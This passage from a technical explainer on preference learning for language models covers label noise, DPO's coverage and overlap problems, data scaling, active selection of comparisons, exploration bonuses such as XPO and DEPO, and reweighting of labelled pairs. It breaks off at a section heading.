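Developers can ask several people to label the same pair. If three independent raters are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. Their votes together provide about 0.45 bits of information, compared with 0.57 bits from three labels on three different pairs. By this measure, labeling new pairs is better unless suitable ones are hard to find.

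Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested the effect of random label noise using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human rater. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so the lower-scoring response won 33.6% of the time. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still improved as the dataset grew, following a curve shaped much like the one without noise, although the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues suggest that averaging out the errors takes extra comparisons. Averaging removes only random errors, however. If raters consistently favor longer answers, more labels will just teach the model that preference more accurately.

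### Responses the data do not cover

The DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of responses in the dataset. In the shopping problem, both solutions add up the prices before subtracting. Training might also shift probability toward solutions that subtract one item at a time, such as "20 − 5 = 15; 15 − 12 = 3". If no pair includes such a solution, the loss doesn't directly measure whether the shift is an improvement. Researchers call this a problem of coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent what the policy will later write.

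Aouad and colleagues work out the consequences in an extreme case. In their theoretical model every response has its own independent reward, drawn from a bell curve, so a label reveals nothing about responses outside the dataset. They prove that no method can raise the average reward above the starting policy's by more than

$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the trained policy and the starting policy, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

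The bound behaves like picking the best of many random draws. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 lies about 3.9 above, so 100 times as many draws gains only about 1.4 standard deviations. The formula also implies that a developer with few labels should keep the policy close to where it started, because beyond a certain $K$ there is no more information to exploit. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the theoretical model exaggerates the difficulty.

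In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) ran a small simulation which suggests that the starting probabilities matter too. They trained a tiny network on four prompts with ten possible responses, two of which appeared in no pair. Responses meant to be on-policy started with a probability of 0.12, and off-policy ones with 0.02. When both the chosen and the rejected responses were on-policy, the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6, and the two unseen responses gained little. An off-policy rejected response starts out unlikely, so DPO soon drives its probability close to zero, and after that the update does little to raise the chosen response. Yan and colleagues built the simulation to amplify these effects, so its numbers do not carry over to language models.

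Online training improves coverage but continually needs fresh labels. Some methods try to avoid this by reweighting old pairs to correct for the policy's drift.

### Responses that overlap

A label should be more useful when the two responses overlap heavily, because an identical opening cancels out of the DPO gradient. However, the model must also be able to represent the two responses differently, and their hidden embeddings may be very similar.

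*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a blog post for ICLR 2025, gives an example of DPO training on a single pair of solutions for the volume of a box measuring 20 by 5 by 6 centimetres. The solutions were identical except that one gave 600 cubic centimetres and the other 500. Both became less likely during training. The model's own answer was 600 at first, 100 at the third step and 600 again by step 3,100.

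The post attributes this to DPO struggling to pick out the tokens that matter when the two responses share most of their tokens. But training on one pair for thousands of steps is very different from ordinary training. Razin and colleagues also found that edit distance did not predict such falls, which is evidence against similar wording alone being the cause. Overlap may well increase the number of labels DPO needs, but this example doesn't show by how much.

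### When DPO needs more labels than two-stage training

The causes above affect both DPO and two-stage training to some degree. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which DPO needs more labels for a reason of its own. The model writes just two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. A list of $d$ numbers, its features, describes each token, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a, b) = \beta\, s \cdot \psi(a) + \beta\, \psi_1(a, b)$$

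Here $\psi(a)$ is the list of features for the first token, $\psi_1(a,b)$ is a single feature of the two tokens together, and $s$ is a sparse list of $d$ weights, meaning that only $k$ of them are nonzero. Yao and colleagues argue that real preferences are often sparse, as when a reader's choice between two articles depends on a few key words.

The reward model has to find only the few nonzero weights in $s$. It can find them with fewer labels if its training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to zero.

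Learning is harder with DPO because the policy generates $a$ before $b$. The best probability for $a$ depends on both the reward for $a$ and how good its likely continuations are. In this construction, part of $\psi_1(a,b)$ depends on all $d$ features of $a$ and is the same for every $b$. That part can't affect which $b$ is generated, so it has to be included in the probability of $a$. The policy's first-token weights are therefore $s$ plus a mostly nonzero vector, so the sparsity is lost.

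Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the predicted reward differences over $n$ training pairs. They prove that this error is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for the penalised reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. The table uses $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$ as an example and omits the unknown constants. Its last column uses a faster rate, $k \log d / n$, which Yao and colleagues proved under a stronger assumption about how the features vary in the data.

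| Training pairs | DPO, error at least | Reward model, error at most | Reward model, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0007 |

With 2,000 pairs, the reward model is clearly better. By 100,000 pairs, its guaranteed maximum error under the slower rate is larger than DPO's minimum error, so the theorem no longer shows which is better. In general, the slower rate separates the two methods only while $n$ is below about $d^2 / (k \log d)$. Under the faster rate, the reward model is better at any number of pairs.

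The proof relies on strong assumptions: rewards are linear in known features, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods already have the correct weights for the second token, and each training response consists of one token written twice. The result also depends heavily on the sparsity penalty, which the usual reward-model loss doesn't include. Without it, the known guarantee for a reward model is also of order $d/n$. The theorem shows that a gap can exist, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is for a real language model.

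Shi and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They trained it as a reward model and with DPO on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a publicly available safety dataset. With fewer pairs, the reward model captured the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. The test did not evaluate the text that the resulting policies would write.

Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO reaches the best policy when the policy model can represent it, even if the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward. Two-stage training may not reach it in that case. If the reward model and the policy share exactly the same limitations, the two methods tie, and online DPO can beat both in at least one constructed case. If only the policy is limited, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, including online DPO. In their experiments,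 online DPO beat two-stage training when they froze most of the reward model, but lost when they froze half of the policy and gave two-stage training a perfect reward model. These results don't measure label efficiency, since the theory assumes unlimited data and online DPO collects new labels during training.

### A test on programming problems

*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* also compares DPO with PPO on increasing shares of one dataset. The training data came from 1,200 programming problems on the practice site LeetCode, with solutions written by GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models. LeetCode checked the solutions, and the results yielded 30,000 pairs. The test set contained 474 newer problems, on which the model scored 21.2% before preference training.

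| Share of the pairs | Number of pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,000 | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| 60% | 18,000 | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 80% | 24,000 | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 30,000 | 19.8% | 25.8% |

PPO improved with every increase, while DPO ended below its starting point. The post reports no repeated runs. If the scores are shares of the 474 test problems, each has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain both DPO's rise and fall and PPO's lead on the smaller subsets. The final gap of 6 points is less likely to be due to chance.

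But the gap may have little to do with the DPO loss. The solutions came from other models, so DPO trained on off-policy data, while PPO generated its own responses and used more computation. The larger subsets also added little variety, because with 25 pairs per problem, a random fifth of the pairs would already include nearly every problem.

The post also argues on theoretical grounds that DPO needs at least $m^n$ samples to learn accurate rewards, where $m$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ is the maximum response length. This number is astronomical for any real model. But the bound would apply only if learning about one response revealed nothing about any other, and neural networks generalise much better than that.

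### Whether more preference data helps

Early work found steady but slow returns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If these are natural logarithms, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. The pattern looked quite different on a second dataset.

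Hou and colleagues studied the policy and the reward model separately. When they trained the policy with reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts, its benchmark scores rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model kept giving it higher scores. They suspect that inaccurate rewards caused the plateau. These prompts had no human comparisons, so the plateau shows only the limits of training longer against one reward model, and more preference labels might still help.

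The reward model did benefit from more data. Hou and colleagues trained it on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, then used it to pick the best of several answers. Accuracy increased with more questions and with more solutions per question. For a dataset of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better. The labels in this test marked individual solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not apply exactly to preference pairs.

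Later studies support parts of this picture. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), increasing the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained policy worse, and the proposed explanation is that good prompts are scarce. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. More data made the models better at spotting planted flaws and, for the larger models, at recognising correct answers, but showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference. Training on the votes first also improved reward models later trained on 7,000 to 800,000 human comparisons, with the largest gains where comparisons were few, so the cheaper votes can replace some of those comparisons.

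In the most systematic measurement, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 simulated comparisons. They used each model to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the best average quality it achieved. The improvement followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing the comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 helps as much as increasing them from 10,000 to 300,000, and another gain of the same size would take about 15 million. The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, but both curves flatten quickly.

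The experiment also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. It used no human raters and trained no policy. The pairs were sampled randomly, so the experiment did not test how much choosing comparisons carefully could improve results with the same number of labels.

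## Choosing which comparisons to label

Generating responses costs far less than judging them, so a developer can produce many more pairs of responses than raters will see and choose which to send them. Researchers call this active preference learning. The developer has to choose before the pairs are labeled, so the choice can rest only on the current model's predictions. Labels won't make some outcomes any easier to predict, so the obvious rule of labeling the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict can waste labels.

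### Ignorance and real ties

A single reward model may give each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning for either of two reasons. It may not have learned anything relevant to the pair yet, in which case a label will teach it something. Or people may be evenly split, in which case another label is equally likely to favor either response, and over time these labels cancel each other out.

An ensemble can distinguish a near-tie from a comparison that the existing labels give too little information to predict. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights. Where the labels provide enough information, the models make similar predictions, even if they all predict a tie. Elsewhere, their predictions vary widely. The table gives invented predictions from four reward models.

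| Pair | Predicted chance that response 1 wins | Average | Variance | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tie | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.001 bits |
| Unexplored | 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.40 bits |
| Settled | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00005 | 0.001 bits |

The last column measures how much one label would reveal about which of the four models is right, assuming each is equally likely to be. It equals $H(\bar p)$ minus the average of $H(p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. If the rater picks response 1 in the unexplored pair, Bayes' rule raises the combined probability of the two models that favored it from 50% to 85%. The same choice in the tied pair changes each model's probability by no more than one percentage point.

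Choosing the pair with the largest variance therefore finds the unexplored pair, while choosing the pair whose average is closest to 50% can't distinguish the unexplored pair from the tie. Selecting by variance works only if the models make different mistakes. If all four have learned to favor longer answers, they will all prefer a long wrong answer and the variance will be small.

### A first test with simulated raters

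Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tried this on Gemini Nano, a small Google model, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro replaced the raters and drew each choice at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. When given the same pair twice, it made the same choice only 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Near-ties were therefore common, and a rule that simply selected pairs with unpredictable outcomes would have used many labels on them.

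For each prompt, Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two for the simulated rater to compare. Dwaracherla and colleagues updated an ensemble of ten small reward networks after every 32 labels but never trained Nano itself. To measure progress, they used the ensemble to pick the best of 100 Nano responses to each test prompt, then compared that response with an ordinary Nano response.

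Picking the pair with the largest variance did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the response it ranks highest, then draws other members until one ranks a different response highest. Both responses in the pair then have some chance of being the best. The variance rule may instead use labels to find out which of two poor responses is worse, which doesn't help identify the best one.

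Dwaracherla and colleagues chose pairs with double Thompson sampling and needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of 30,000 labeled random pairs. The best rule they found that used a single reward model instead of an ensemble did much worse.

### Updating the policy as labels arrive

Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind later extended the approach to training the language model itself. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and repeated the following loop:

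1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, sampling every token from the five most probable ones.
2. For each prompt, 100 reward heads predict the winner of all 120 possible pairs. The pair whose predicted probabilities vary most across the heads goes to the rater.
3. The 64 resulting choices update the main reward model, and then each of the 100 heads separately.
4. The policy learns from the updated reward model's judgement of the labeled pair, and of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.
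5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and learns from the reward model's scores for them, without any new labels.

A head is a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a reward. Sharing one large network among 100 heads makes the ensemble practical, because the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. Both start with random weights, but training changes only one of them. The fixed network keeps the heads' reward estimates different until the trainable one learns from labels to compensate for it.

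One prompt was a request to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would be almost useless. Asghari and colleagues produced this example before any training on labels, when the variance could reflect only how differently the model represented the two responses. Once training begins, the variance also depends on what the heads have learned from the labels.

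The 2026 method thus uses the variance rule that had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. The rule can waste labels on poor responses, but this may matter less here because the policy writes fewer of them as it improves during training.

### The constant that prevents collapse

Previous online methods of this kind improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the update follows

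$$\left( p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon \right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

together with a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's recent weights. Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ wins, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that they call an "affirmative nudge".

The update uses every pair in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response an 80% chance of being preferred, then without the nudge the better response has a weight of 0.3 and the worse one −0.3. A nudge of, say, $\epsilon = 0.05$ raises the weights to 0.35 and −0.25, so the pair as a whole gains probability. Saving an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

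It isn't obvious why adding a constant to every weight helps. If the policy learned from random samples of its full distribution, the constant would make no difference on average. It can matter here because sampling is limited to the five most probable tokens and the method then selects particular responses. The constant resembles the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO, though their term raised the likelihood of only the chosen response.

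### How far the tenfold saving goes

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched an offline version trained on 200,000. The offline version used ordinary two-stage training on pairs from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues measured performance by win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. They drew these and the training prompts from a varied collection that included writing, coding and mathematics. They say earlier active methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on much narrower sets of prompts.

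The factor of ten comes from selecting pairs, updating the policy as labels arrive, and the nudge. Online training with random pairs and no ensemble did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance improved on that.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, made the choices and judged the final win rates. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and its standards never change. Asghari and colleagues argue that these choices are complex enough to be a fair test, because the reward model is much larger than the Gemma policy and was trained on real human feedback. Still, the result shows how quickly a policy can learn one reward model's preferences, and human raters might be less consistent. The policy was also small by 2026 standards.

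The baseline was not DPO either. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but their best variant did only somewhat better than offline training and much worse than the online method. This doesn't rule out better variants, and researchers are still working on the approach, for example in ActiveDPO (Lin and colleagues, 2026).

Their most striking claim is that a million labels chosen this way would match a billion used offline, a thousandfold saving. No experiment came near those numbers. They fitted the curve

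$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5 \left( \frac{n}{a} \right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and extended both curves. The billion-label point lies 5,000 times beyond the largest offline run. On curves of this form, the saving grows as a power of $n$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, that power must be about 1.2. If it were 0.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%, and a plateau in either would change it completely.

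### Selecting pairs for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to turn into an ensemble, but its log-ratios provide an implicit reward for every response. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used the implicit reward to select pairs. In each round their model wrote two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and they ranked the pairs by

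$$\beta\, \big| h_\theta(x, y_1) - h_\theta(x, y_2) \big|$$

They sent the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to GPT-4 for labeling, then retrained the model from its starting weights on all the labels collected so far. They wanted to find the model's confident errors, because the labels that correct them have the largest coefficients in the DPO gradient.

They also tried predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model's responses to a prompt vary. They estimated it by sampling eight responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities. A third option was to pick high-entropy prompts first and then the largest gaps among them. They tested two models with about 800 million parameters, one for completing film reviews positively and one for summarising Reddit posts. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries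 for posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The selection method made no difference in the first batch because the model had not yet been trained on GPT-4's preferences. After that, selecting pairs with large gaps usually helped. On reviews, 512 labels chosen this way did almost as well as 768 random ones. Selecting by entropy alone did about as well as random selection, probably because entropy measures how varied the model's responses might be, not whether the model can rank them.

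Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion about gaps. They started with a Llama-3-8B model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 10,000 examples. The model wrote eight responses to each new prompt, giving 28 possible pairs, and a reward model supplied the labels. Labeling the pair with the smallest gap worked better than labeling a random pair, and labeling the one with the largest gap worked worst. The order was the same when they kept one random pair per prompt and ranked the pairs across all prompts. In that test, performance dropped when they added the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000.

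The advantage of small gaps lasted through three more rounds. Random selection helped at first and then made the policy worse, while small-gap selection improved it in every round. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's win rate against GPT-4's responses was 13.5% when the early rounds used more prompts than the later ones, and 12.1% when the later rounds used more.

Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models' starting points. Muldrew and colleagues began with a model that had seen no preference labels and gave it only a few hundred, so it made many confident errors, and correcting them changed it a lot. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a pair changes the model most when its predicted preference probability is far from the true one. Once the model's confidence is justified, a large gap between its scores for two responses means it has little left to learn from that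 pair.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model correctly ranked only 63% of the pairs chosen for having the largest gap for each prompt, compared with 55% of those chosen for the smallest. It misranked more than a third of the large-gap pairs, yet labeling large-gap pairs did harm. Large gaps also tended to occur where the policy had moved furthest from the reference model, so more training on those pairs may have pushed it further in the same direction.

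As described at the start of this section, a small gap from a single model can mean either that the model hasn't learned which response is better or that the two are about equally good. The experiment's labels came from a reward model, which can label near-ties consistently, so ties looked more useful than they would be with human raters. People may also take longer to label close calls, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every label as equally expensive.

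### How many labels a near-tie deserves

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose pairs based on both how small the estimated reward difference is and how uncertain that estimate is. Their goal is to identify the better response in every pair of a fixed collection. For each pair, the method keeps an estimate of the reward difference and a margin of error. It then labels the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty", which is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. In this invented example, that is pair B.

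| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would pick pair A, even though every value in its range, which starts at 0.5, favors the same response. A rule based only on small differences would pick pair C, where more labels can barely change the estimate.

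Theoretical work on this problem had mostly given worst-case guarantees, which are the same for easy and hard collections. Zhao and Jun prove one that depends on the collection. It is for a more elaborate method built on the same idea, and its leading term is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \frac{V_\lambda(z)}{\Delta(z)^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels given to each pair, $\Delta(z)$ is the true reward difference for pair $z$, and $V_\lambda(z)$ measures how uncertain the estimate of that difference remains under that division of labels. Halving a pair's reward difference makes it four times as demanding. They also prove that no method with the same reliability can need far fewer labels than $\rho^*$ implies, as long as the reward differences aren't too large.

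The benefit is clearest with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one has a small difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule based only on margins of error needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. The rule in the table needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

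Zhao and Jun conclude that near-ties are worth labeling. This seems to contradict the argument for ensembles, but the two approaches have different goals. With a reward difference of 0.1, raters prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and identifying the better response from votes on that pair alone takes roughly 1,500 labels. Those labels are necessary if every pair must be ranked correctly, but they add almost nothing when training a policy, because either response would do. The theory assumes that there are no exact ties, since no number of labels could resolve one. The value of labeling near-ties depends on how a more accurate reward model translates into a better policy, which Zhao and Jun leave open.

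### Exploration bonuses

All these rules select from responses that a model has already written, so they can rarely select the best kind of response if the model almost never writes it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary online DPO can fail for this reason. Their example has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a tiny probability. Online DPO then has a substantial chance of staying far from the best policy for at least $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.01 but only 6 when it is 0.05, and the result doesn't apply when it is 0.1. The problem is serious only if the developer wants the policy to move very far from the reference model.

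Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y$. A rater compares them, and the next policy minimises

$$\sum_{i} -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \big[ h_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) - h_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i}) \big] \Big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

over all pairs so far. The second sum is the exploration bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. It makes the reference model's responses less likely, so other responses must become more likely. If the reference model nearly always solves the shopping problem by adding up the prices, the bonus shifts some probability to other approaches, such as subtracting one item at a time. When those are worse, the labels will show it and the first sum will push them back down.

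The bonus follows a reinforcement learning principle called optimism, which means acting as if untested options were as good as the evidence allows. In the equation behind DPO, $r = \beta h^* + \beta \log Z$, $h^*$ is the log-ratio and $\beta \log Z$ is the best penalised reward that any policy can achieve on the prompt. If a response's reward is fixed, a lower log-ratio implies a higher $\beta \log Z$. Lowering the log-ratios of the reference model's responses therefore amounts to assuming that better responses exist.

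Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ labels, the best policy XPO has produced falls short of the optimal penalised reward by at most about

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log(|\Pi|\, T / \delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards, $V_{\max}$ limits the size of $\beta$ times any log-ratio, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. $C_{\text{cov}}$ describes how hard the candidates are to cover. It is the smallest number $C$ for which some single distribution exists such that no candidate writes any response more than $C$ times as often as that distribution does. Earlier guarantees required the reference model itself to provide this coverage. XPO's does not, so it can hold even when the reference model almost never writes the best response.

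The bound is far too loose to predict how many labels are needed. If rewards span a range of 5, the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is already about 22,000. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. This becomes harder as $\beta$ shrinks, but the bonus should help most when $\beta$ is small.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with three rounds of XPO had a win rate of 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 27.2% and 24.9%. These differences could be due to chance, since Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points. XPO also came close to a published model that had used four times as many responses, scoring lower on AlpacaEval 2 and higher on Arena-Hard.

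XPO's bonus doesn't keep track of which kinds of comparison raters have already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that bonuses like this are hard to estimate from limited data. A policy may give up on a kind of response after a few unfavorable labels and then rarely write it again, so the mistake persists. Their method, DEPO, describes each pair by a list of numbers $\psi$ that a frozen copy of the language model computes from the two responses. It adds up past comparisons in a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix, and gives a new pair an uncertainty of

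$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale. Suppose $\psi$ has two coordinates, $\lambda$ is 1, and all 99 comparisons so far had $\psi = (1, 0)$. Another pair of that kind has an uncertainty of $0.1\gamma$, while a pair with $\psi = (0, 1)$ has one of $\gamma$, ten times as much. DEPO adds $b$ to the implicit reward difference inside its exploration bonus, so unfamiliar comparisons get the benefit of the doubt.

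In practice, Zhang and colleagues compute the bonus on stored pairs, because sampling new responses for it would take too long. The uncertainty changes only how much each stored response counts. With $b = 1$, a response whose implicit reward has fallen to −3 counts 2.3 times as much as with $b = 0$, while one whose implicit reward is still zero counts about a fifth less. The extra weight therefore goes mainly to responses that training has already made unlikely, perhaps too early. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier exploration methods. Their theoretical guarantee adapts to how varied the collected comparisons are, but assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features.

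## Weighting and filtering comparisons already labelled

After raters have labelled a set of comparisons, the developer can still decide how much each one counts in training. This saves no labels, since raters have already provided them, but it may improve what the model learns from them. A weighting or filtering rule can also check each label against a model's prediction, which active selection can't do because it chooses comparisons before raters label them.

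### One weight per pair

The general form of the loss gives pair $i$ a weight $\omega_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \omega_i \log \sigma(u_i)$$

As before, $u_i$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the pair's two log-ratios. Ordinary DPO sets every weight $\omega_i$ to 1, while filtering sets some of them to 0. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as including the pair twice. In the gradient, the weight multiplies the pair's coefficient, which becomes $\omega_i\,\beta\,\sigma(-u_i)$. A pair weight can therefore reduce the influence of a bad pair but can't separate good steps from bad ones within a response.

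### Weights that imitate on-policy data

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights old, off-policy pairs to make them behave more like on-policy ones. The weights come from a thought experiment in which one repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and keeps the pair only if the dataset has a label for it. After enough samples, each labeled pair would have appeared in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$. Using that product as the pair's weight gives the same loss without any sampling.

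In practice the product is far too small and varies far too much. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 in this case. They also correct for how sure the model is at each point, since otherwise a story would get a lower weight than a calculation even if the policy had written both. The weight becomes $\omega = q(x, y_c)\, q(x, y_r)$, with

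$$q(x,y) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2} \right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled at that point. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.38 and the three ratios are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. Training treats the weight as a constant, so gradient descent can't lower the loss simply by making both responses improbable.

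Because of the averaging, the practical weight is a heuristic inspired by the derivation, and it varies much less between pairs than the thought experiment implies. Suppose the policy gives every token in one pair twice the probability of every token in another, and all four responses have 100 tokens. The exact product would give the likelier pair $2^{200}$ times the weight of the other, while the geometric means give it 4 times the weight.

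Zhou and colleagues tested it on an off-policy dataset and a mixed one. The off-policy dataset was a version of the public UltraFeedback collection, with 63,000 pairs of responses written by GPT-4, Llama-2 and other models. For the mixed dataset, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers and averaged over five runs.

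| Starting model | Pairs | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Off-policy | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Off-policy | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mixed | 44.2% | 45.8% |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.7 points, so only the last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Mistral trained on off-policy pairs scored 22.0% with the weight but without its correction for confidence, so the correction accounted for more than half of the gain.

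Fresh data helped much more than weighting. Switching Mistral to the mixed set raised plain DPO's score by 17 points, while reweighting the old pairs raised it by about 4. The mixed set also had new labels and responses from a strong model, so not all of the 17 points come from the data being on-policy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap.

They also tried weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as the full weight. Using only the chosen response always did worse than the full weight, and in most settings it did worse than plain DPO. This makes some sense, because training against a response that the policy would never generate changes little about what it does generate, as in the small simulation by Yan and colleagues. But a chosen response may be useful because the policy wouldn't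 have generated it, and a weight based on its probability gives those pairs less weight.

Rejected responses still don't have to be on-policy, since Olmo 3 improved after DPO on pairs written entirely by other models. A simpler explanation for part of WPO's advantage may be that a pair's weight shrinks as training makes its rejected response less likely. This weakens any further push against that response and might limit likelihood displacement.

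### An objection to the weight

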